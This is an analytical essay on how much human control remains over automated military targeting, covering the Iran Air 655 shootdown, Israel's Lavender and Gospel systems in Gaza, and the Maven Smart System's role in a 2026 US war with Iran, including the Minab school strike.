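In 1988, US warships were protecting oil tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The year before, the captain of the frigate USS Stark had decided not to fire at an Iraqi jet, which then hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot first.

On 3 July, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner did not answer their warnings, probably because the pilot was not listening on those channels. The crew told their captain, Will Rogers III, that it was descending towards the ship, and at 10:51 he decided to fire.

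The Aegis system's data showed that the airliner was climbing, but no senior officer checked it. Bode and Watts note that the officer responsible for air defence would have seen the correct altitude if he had looked. CSET also says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the Pentagon's inquiry, as quoted by Bode and Watts, found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to "human judgment".

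Automation bias does not explain this error. The crew overlooked good data, whereas most laboratory participants who went wrong had followed bad advice from a machine. Closer attention to the software might have saved the airliner, and advice to be more sceptical of it would not have helped. The frigate USS Sides received the same radar data over a link. Its captain did not think the aircraft was behaving like a fighter and held his fire, though his ship was apparently not in the gun battle. His specialists recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

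Ding puts more of the blame on the software's design. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. By his account, the Navy's review of the software requirements was one meeting of a few hours.

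The crew may also have looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis seems to have automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned the old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked for the altitude of 4474 would then have received accurate data about a plane that really was descending. Paying attention to the machine would have helped only someone who knew the number had changed. Others think the crew misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude. Either way, the display made the mistake easier. The Navy seems to have accepted this, since it changed the displays after a seven-year research project.

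| Aircraft | What the system showed | What the people concluded | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The same | The battery's crew launched a missile |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | The same | The command centre ordered two missiles |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft of unknown type | A descending fighter | The captain decided to fire |

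### Two services with similar machines

CSET compares Patriot and Aegis because they offer much the same range of manual and automatic modes, but the services use these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said the training relied on rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. CSET concludes that the Army biased its crews towards the machine and the Navy towards human decisions, and that neither approach prevents every accident.

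The evidence about the Navy is weaker than the comparison suggests. CSET quotes a training manual that warns sailors about IFF equipment failing, but the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. It also instructs them that if time is short and they get no correct IFF response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule might well have shot down the Tornado too, even if they distrusted the equipment.

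The Vincennes crew was also a poor test of what experienced people can do with Aegis. No Aegis cruiser had been in combat before, and several senior crew members were uncomfortable with the computers. One officer responsible for the ship's weapons reportedly used his screen to hold sticky notes.

In December 2024 the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

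### Have armies come to accept less control?

Bode and Watts examined 28 air-defence systems and several accidents, including the downing of Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns. They argue that decades of automation have turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, and that governments have come to regard this reduced role as appropriate. Some close-range defensive guns and missiles engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. Bode and Watts think that a lower standard of human control exists in practice, though nobody announced it, and that it undermines the effort at the UN to define a higher one.

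They propose that control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system chooses targets and where it fails, understands the surrounding situation, and can question the system's choices. The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little understanding of the system or the situation, and very little ability to question the system's choices. Captain Rogers had the authority to question everything, but he and his crew misunderstood the situation.

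An unspoken standard is hard to prove, and accidents are an unrepresentative sample of crew behaviour. Some official policy supports the argument. Directive 3000.09, for example, exempts many operator-supervised defensive weapons from senior review. But the Defense Science Board responded to the 2003 shootdowns by calling for more human control, and commanders imposed so much that it hampered the weapon. Bode and Watts reply that such changes were tactical and did not make governments reconsider whether to keep adding automation. That is fair, but a small human role is easier to justify when intercepting an incoming missile than when choosing targets on the ground, where there is usually more time.

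### Who took the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the technology. This protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's main examples are civilian, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She expects the pattern mostly immediately after highly publicised accidents, before anyone has had time to investigate the machine.

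The authorities did not blame the Patriot crews, though they seem like obvious candidates for blame. Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty IFF, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). No one faced charges or discipline. A British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the incident had no single cause, and the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, which makes it hard to say who should answer for the deaths. Central Command also disciplined no one over the F/A-18, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. White's father, a former combat pilot, said that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible. The investigations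 took more than a year, which may have helped the crews.

The Vincennes case looks more like a crumple zone. The official investigation and congressional hearings identified human error as the main cause. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Pentagon's 153-page report and none to RCA, which built Aegis. The inquiry probably neglected the designers, but Rogers did bear responsibility, because he had far more control than the Patriot crews. He chose when to fire, and another captain with the same data chose not to.

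A 2020 case fits the idea better. An Iranian crew using a Russian-made Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176 people. Superiors had warned the crew that cruise missiles were coming. Bode and Watts report that the operator tried to get authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Iranian officials blamed human error, and a general said that any mistake "was made by one of our members".

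Lenient findings can also affect how future operators behave. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed the software and the rules, and investigators cleared them. The captain of the Stark held his fire and lost 37 sailors. An operator who compares those outcomes may reasonably decide that agreeing with the machine is safer, even when something about the target looks wrong.

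## Israel's target databases in Gaza

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Israeli intelligence officers choosing targets in Gaza after October 2023 seldom had such a short deadline, since many of the targets were buildings, or people who would be at home all night. One of them nevertheless told a journalist that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person, though the Israeli military says its rules require much more than that.

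The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, the military's leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking Hamas fighters. Kingsley (2024) reports in the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that within days the air force used up much of its "target bank", a database of militants and sites that analysts had vetted before the war. Intelligence officers came under intense pressure to find more targets.

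### Which building, which person, and when

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation describes it as software that combines the estimates of hundreds of predictive algorithms, which search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. If a recommendation passes an analyst's vetting, a senior officer adds it to the target bank. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army. He said that the army had sometimes found 50 targets in Gaza in a year in the past, but that the machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

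Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, for the same two outlets, that the Lavender system gives almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer about what it believes is either Lavender or a tool using the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabeled learning. Engineers give the software data on people the military already suspects and on a much larger population whose status is unknown, and the software looks for others who resemble the suspects. A person's score might rise because they share a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or because they often change phones or addresses, as people fleeing a bombardment also do.

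A third tool, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", tracks mobile phones and alerts officers when someone on a list reaches a particular place, often the family home. It is not used to decide whether that person is a militant. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

### From a score to a strike

Abraham relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war, none of whom he named. For suspected junior militants, they described roughly this sequence:

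1. Lavender scores residents using surveillance data.
2. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.
3. An officer checks that the target is a man, for instance by listening to his voice.
4. Officers enter the name in a tracking tool, which alerts them when he seems to be at home.
5. Software estimates how many civilians are in the house, and officers compare the number with a limit.
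6. The air force bombs the house, sometimes hours later.

The threshold determined how many people Lavender marked. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number kept changing and peaked at 37,000. On days when officers ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software also marked police officers and civil defence workers. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. This would have made the software more likely to pick out civilians who communicated in similar ways to those employees.

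At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the software was right about 90% of the time. From then on, the officers said, they had to treat its output much like an order. They did not need to find out why it had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence, but they still checked that the target was male. Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group, have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human".

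B. did not think this was entirely unreasonable. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth the time, and that the army had to accept some mistakes.

The estimate of civilians in a house was also largely automatic:

expected civilians = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood's residents still there

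The software estimated how many people were in a house by multiplying the number who had lived there by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who remained. A house of ten counted as five if half the neighbourhood had left. According to Kingsley, the military estimated that share from mobile-phone signals in each of 620 sectors of Gaza, so power cuts could make a crowded district look empty. The formula also did not account for people who had moved into other homes. One of Abraham's sources recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

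Delays caused further mistakes. In one case that Abraham reports, officers understood that a target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. The target had moved his family elsewhere, but two other families with children were inside.

### What the figures would mean

If these accounts are accurate, checking all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 person-hours, so ten officers could finish in two 12-hour shifts. With an error rate of 10%, the software would have wrongly marked 3,700 of them. The check would remove any women wrongly marked, but none of the men.

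The number of people to check does not by itself explain why the checks were so short. Spending twenty minutes on each person would have taken about 12,300 person-hours. The Post reports that the military's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war, who could have done this in about 41 hours each if they had no other duties. B. said he checked dozens of people a day, but even 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. He presumably had other work, but commanders seem to have decided that junior suspects did not merit more time.

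The 10% error rate may be too low. At that rate, 33,300 of the 37,000 people listed would be militants, but +972 Magazine put Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Even allowing for Islamic Jihad, the software would have had to find almost every militant in Gaza while making few mistakes. More likely, the sample came from a shorter list with a stricter threshold, or the staff checking it counted anyone affiliated with Hamas as a correct result, even if they did not fight.

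The sample may also have missed some kinds of error. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Someone checking only whether the militant belonged to Hamas would not notice that another person now had the phone.

The army could hardly have learned the true error rate from its strikes. Abraham's sources said that when the target was a junior suspect, the army stopped checking whom it had killed. Eleven officers told Kingsley that even when the military reviewed strikes, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed.

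### The military's reply

The military responded to the Lavender allegations in April 2024 in a statement published by the Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The military said analysts must independently examine each target, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

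IDF (2024), a longer explanation that the military last updated on 19 October 2026, sets out the procedure. An analyst identifies the target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, taking legal and humanitarian considerations into account. Each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. Neither a suggestion from the Gospel nor an entry in Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target. According to the military, both tools reduce errors by showing analysts more of the relevant intelligence.

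The last point is plausible, since an analyst who can compare several sources is more likely to notice a contradiction. But the explanation describes only what the rules require, with no figures for how long analysts spent on each target or how many suggestions they rejected. If B.'s account is true, his unit was breaking these rules, but the rules alone are not evidence either way.

Some of the reply is also hard to reconcile with earlier statements by Israeli officers. On 2 November 2023, the military's spokesperson said that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions.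 He may have been describing a tool other than Lavender, but the April denial covered every AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

### What later reporting supports

The two American newspapers found evidence for part of the most important allegation. Three officers told Kingsley that some units considered a man a confirmed militant just because Lavender listed him. Officers in other units said they confirmed a man only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The military denied that relying on Lavender alone was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

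The Post's sources said that a Lavender prediction originally needed support from two pieces of human-derived intelligence, and that the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. But the Post reports that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, so the 20-second check was not universal.

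| Claim | Evidence | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel suggests buildings to attack | The military's own statements | Confirms it, but says analysts identify the targets |
| A tool alerts officers when a listed person reaches a place | Unnamed officers, and confirmation by a human rights group | Its long explanation does not mention the tool |
| Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants | Unnamed sources in two investigations | Calls Lavender a database |
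| Some units relied on Lavender with little or no other evidence | Unnamed sources in three investigations | Denies that this was policy |
| Officers could risk up to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant | Unnamed officers and a military order | Accepts that the rules changed, but says it assesses each strike individually |
| Lavender marked 37,000 people, with a 10% error rate and 20-second checks | Abraham's officers alone | Denies that such a kill list existed |

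The three investigations may not be fully independent, because some of the same people could have spoken to more than one of them. Abraham's sources also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said that it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If so, it ended at about the time the army approved the minimal check, and few strikes can have depended on that check. Another said that officers were adding tens of thousands of names to the tracking tools a few weeks later.

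Even a conscientious reviewer could lack important information. According to the Post, an analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, quotes the military's assurance that a person who knows Arabic checks machine translations. But one intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

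RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge these reports without access to the systems. Its author at first thought the Gospel played a fairly limited role in targeting, but the reporting on Lavender challenged many of those early assumptions. The article concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### The legal dispute

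The law of war allows an army to attack a member of an enemy's armed wing even when he is off duty at home, as the military points out and one of Abraham's sources agreed. Lawyers disagree mainly about how thoroughly officers must verify that a man is a militant, and how many civilians they may kill in an attack on him.

Human Rights Watch argues that the legality of the tools depends on how officers use them. The law presumes that people are civilians, while Lavender in effect creates a presumption that some of them are targets. If forces act on its ratings without sufficient scrutiny or additional information and harm civilians as a result, they violate the law and may commit war crimes. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a September 2026 interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, goes further, concluding that Lavender itself violates humanitarian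 law. Human Rights Watch's view seems more persuasive, because an analyst could lawfully treat a high score as a reason to investigate someone, and the violation would come from attacking that person without investigating.

The legal commentary *Beyond The Headlines* argues that criticism of Israel's "data-driven factory" partly misunderstands how the military functions. The objection is reasonable against accounts in which a program appears to order a strike by itself, since several people normally act between a recommendation and an attack. It is weaker against officers' own testimony that they did little at their stage. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that Western armed forces must adopt AI to compete with rivals such as China. He called AI a game-changer for pace but did not think it was one for quality.

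The limit of 20 civilians is not necessarily unlawful, because an officer who may risk 20 lives can still decide that killing a lookout does not justify risking two. But Abraham's sources said that nobody weighed individual cases, and the limit would then replace the judgment that proportionality requires. On 8 October, the high command also allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called this a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might take it for a quota they had to reach. The military removed the daily limit two days after setting it.

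The National (2024) reports that David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, urged people not to credit the software with "almost supernatural powers". He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. +972 itself later published an article arguing that human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare. People chose the threshold, the limit on civilian deaths and the brief check. But they could not have compiled a list of tens of thousands of junior suspects by hand in a few weeks, so the software made the policy feasible. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, adds that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

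### Whether any definition covers the practice

Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, says the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapon systems, because a human separately decides on and carries out each attack. The US directive does not bind Israel, but its definition would also exclude the tools, because an officer approved each man as a target. The UN characterisation would not cover Lavender either, unless the military had connected it directly to weapons, which nobody has reported.

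The best argument for calling the practice autonomous is that an officer who accepts everyone scoring above a threshold chooses only a class of targets and leaves the software to decide who belongs to it, much as an operator does when sending a weapon after any tank of a certain model. B. said of the people they bombed, "We didn't go through them one by one". But a person still individually approved each man as a target in the 20-second check, however little that check achieved. Separate crews also flew the aircraft and dropped the bombs, so the system was not formally autonomous.

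The targeting system may still have been functionally autonomous for men whom Lavender wrongly marked, because checking for a male voice could not save them. This would fail the test of meaningful human control that Roff and Moyes proposed in 2016, since the officer approved the computer's target without clearly knowing who the man was. States have not adopted that test as law, but the law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. An officer who had time to read the intelligence but only listened for a male voice probably did not meet that duty. He would also have broken the Israeli military's own directive, which requires an independent examination of every target and is stricter about human review than any of the definitions of an autonomous weapon.

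## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 war with Iran

The Israeli military plays down its targeting software, calling Lavender simply a database, while American officials are much more eager to talk about theirs. In 2026 they credited the Maven Smart System with helping US forces strike thousands of targets in Iran. On the first day of the war, missiles also hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, and members of Congress soon asked whether Maven had selected the school as a target.

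### From sensor feeds to an approved strike

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for threats with software. Google was an early partner but pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over, according to Democracy Now!. Just Security, citing Katrina Manson's book, describes an early combat use in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. By May 2026 the system had more than 50,000 users.

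In his statement to Congress that month, Stanley said good detection models had not been enough because analysts still worked with PowerPoint slides and turned between eight disconnected screens. So Maven's engineers joined military units, studied how staff made decisions and built the software around that. CNN describes a video from March in which he demonstrated the software and said the work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right".

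A strike planned in Maven goes through roughly these steps:

1. The software combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display.
2. Computer-vision models label objects in the images, and analysts check the labels.
3. A detection that looks like a potential target enters a workflow, where military leaders consider it.
4. The software ranks the potential targets by strategic importance.
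5. It recommends a weapon for each one and generates a strike package, the plan for carrying out the attack.
6. It drafts a legal justification for the strike.
7. A person approves or rejects the target.

The account of the legal draft in step 6 comes from a March 2026 report in Air Force Times, which attributes both the ranking and the drafting to Claude. A draft could help a military lawyer by gathering the relevant facts. But a lawyer who starts from a finished argument for the attack has to work out what it omits, and if the argument draws its facts from the database that the target came from, it will repeat any mistakes in them.

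In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo making Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. In the memo, he also pushed every military service to adopt it by September.

### What Claude and Grok did

Language models can read the written reports that make up much of intelligence, while computer vision can find objects such as trucks in photographs. Accounts differ on what one such language model, Claude, did in the war with Iran. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the war, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.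 The Decoder made the strongest claim, reporting that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Some of this disagreement may be about wording. If Claude reads a report and marks a warehouse as a point of interest, and an analyst then nominates the warehouse as a target, one journalist could write that Claude suggested a target and another that it did not create one. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon apparently allowed Claude's role under either description, since a person approved the strike. Hours before the attack began, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but Olson notes that removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months.

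xAI's model, Grok, was also in Maven during the war. The evidence for this is unusually good, because it comes from a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief AI officer submitted in June 2026 in a lawsuit against xAI. According to Just Security, the official stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven that deployed "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

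That sentence establishes the pace of the campaign, which was calculated earlier as about three minutes per target for a single approver's post. It is much less informative about Grok, because "contributed to workflows" could describe a model that summarised weather reports or one that ranked every target. The official was also writing for a court case about a supplier and had no need to explain how anyone reviewed the targets.

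### Maven's accuracy

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early testing, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate dropped to 30% in snow. Air Force Times gives the 60% and 84% figures for objects in general, and says Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

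The published figures do not make clear what kind of mistakes made up the other 40%. If Maven overlooked 40 of every 100 tanks, a person approving its recommendations would never see those tanks, and the main harm would be that the enemy kept them. If 40 of every 100 things it labelled as tanks were something else, reviewers would have to catch each error before an attack, which is far more dangerous for civilians. The comparison is also with analysts working alone, whereas in practice an analyst looks at an image that Maven has already labelled. The accuracy of the two together does not seem to be public.

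Software can also give wrong answers with high confidence. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," he said, and he blamed the training data. A reviewer who used that confidence score to decide which targets to check again would have skipped most of the mistakes.

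No newer accuracy percentage for Maven had appeared by early December 2026. The models have probably improved a good deal since the early tests. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can search large datasets "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", but he gave no error rate. He reported that the number of users had quadrupled, daily AI data consumption had risen eightfold, and the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The best staffing figure also predates the war. It comes from the army exercise described earlier, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 from 2003.

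Ukrainian companies that build armed drones are more cautious about what such software can do. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the drone maker Aero Center, said in the Military Times article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it better suited to large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. Many of Iran's fixed bases fit that description. All the Ukrainian drone makers that spoke to Military Times, including Aero Center, said they leave the final strike decision to a human operator.

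### Officials on the final decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in a video early in the war that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* quotes his assurance from the same video: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

No public evidence shows that this was untrue in Iran. It would be hard to check, though, and an earlier case suggests that even the department might struggle to do so. Newswav describes Abdul-Rahman, who died in February 2024 during dozens of American attacks in Iraq and Syria, as the first known civilian killed in a series of airstrikes that the US acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI. Asked about reports of civilian deaths in AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, the department replied that it could not determine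 whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If the records do not show whether software recommended a target, nobody can count how many of its bad recommendations people rejected.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war and a school day in Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Later reports give death tolls from about 150 to 180, and a Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children among the dead.

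The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the same compound. It was one of more than 30 schools of that name for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Those ties help explain why the school was there, but they did not make it a lawful target.

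By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite photograph from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and the school had its own website. But US databases still listed the whole compound as a military site. The New Arab dates the entry to well over ten years before the strike, so it was probably accurate when written.

Nobody corrected it, partly because few people were looking. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the information, had long given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Then President Trump made the navy a top priority of the war, and records that had been unimportant for years became urgent. An analyst had noted the changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the main database, and officials ignored warnings to recheck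 old intelligence. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, adds that senior commanders did not want to delay the target lists significantly, and that staff added the Iranian targets to a strike list shortly before the attack.

The Pentagon has still not published its own account. Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. By 11 March, a preliminary US inquiry had found that American forces had probably fired the missiles, possibly because of outdated targeting data. An independent team gave its findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted in a CNN report in Egypt Independent said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps".

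Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), published on 19 May, quoted Cooper as saying that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding the results. In September the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the report, nearly finished for months, would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. It had not appeared by early December.

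### Whether AI contributed

Without that report, the best evidence about AI comes from officials who spoke to journalists, and their accounts changed in emphasis between March and September.

Accounts published in March mostly cleared the software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who pointed to stale data that people had compiled and then fed to Maven. A Just Security legal analysis of the strike noted that investigators were considering whether an AI-assisted system had erred, but that officials had called this unlikely. A Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried also reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

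In September Bloomberg reported on the unpublished inquiry in more detail. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the inquiry's findings as outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. With Maven, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command apparently expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on a site, but it did not do so for Minab.

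That headline overstates what the investigators found, and so does the headline of a French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. In both articles, excessive use of Maven is one of several contributing factors. The spring and autumn accounts are also easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. The sources in March mainly explained how a school came to have a military label, and people were responsible for that. The later findings are about why nobody removed the label in time.

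| Possible part played by AI | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| It mistook the school for a military site | None, and the database entry is probably older than Project Maven |
| It nominated or ranked the site for attack | None that names this site, though Maven was in use for target selection that day |
| It shortened the check | Investigators' reported findings about target lists in general, with no time given for this site |
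| It made staff less likely to look for old data | Reports that some staff expected Maven to flag such problems |

The last row looks like an error of omission. It differs slightly from the laboratory version, in which Skitka's students had an aid that was supposed to announce every event. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

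Palantir has since added a function to Maven that is meant to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". Central Command has also tightened its procedures and now uses AI more often to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new function could do a lot of good, because comparing thousands of old records with recent satellite images is tedious for people and fairly easy for software. A program that had checked the 2018 photograph might well have flagged the entry for Minab. But such a function will also miss things, and reviewers will repeat the earlier mistake if they take the absence of a warning as proof that a site is safe to attack.

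### How people could have made the same mistake without AI

A staff without AI could have bombed the school through a series of ordinary steps. An analyst would have recorded the compound correctly before someone built a wall through it and opened a school on one side. Years later, an officer would have copied the coordinates from the database into a target folder, and reviewers comparing the two would have found that they matched. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after a similar check in 1999, years before Maven existed.

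Decisions that required no software also removed other protections. Hegseth had ordered the staff who work on preventing civilian harm cut by about 90%. At Central Command, their number fell from ten to one. According to Erfan's summary, none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

By speeding up targeting, software lets old records do damage more often. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Just Security describes as ten times the number that staff could process before Maven. If one database entry in 200 were dangerously out of date (an invented figure), a staff processing 100 targets a day would include such an entry about every second day. At 1,000 targets a day, it would include about five a day, even if the software made no mistakes of its own. Semafor also noted that automation might be more precise than people and still produce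 deadly errors at scale.

It is harder to know whether the school would have survived a slower campaign. If there had been a tenth as many targets, analysts might have had time to look at a recent photograph, or commanders might have left the site for another day. But naval bases were near the top of the president's list, so this base could easily have been among the first hundred targets. The record had also been wrong for about ten years, and for most of that time there was no time pressure.

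Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That is persuasive for this target. The information reasonably available to the attackers included public satellite images and a school website. There was also time to check it, since the building was not going to move and the United States chose the day the war began. The duty to take precautions is the same whether a person or a program put the site on the list.

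### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentioned growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

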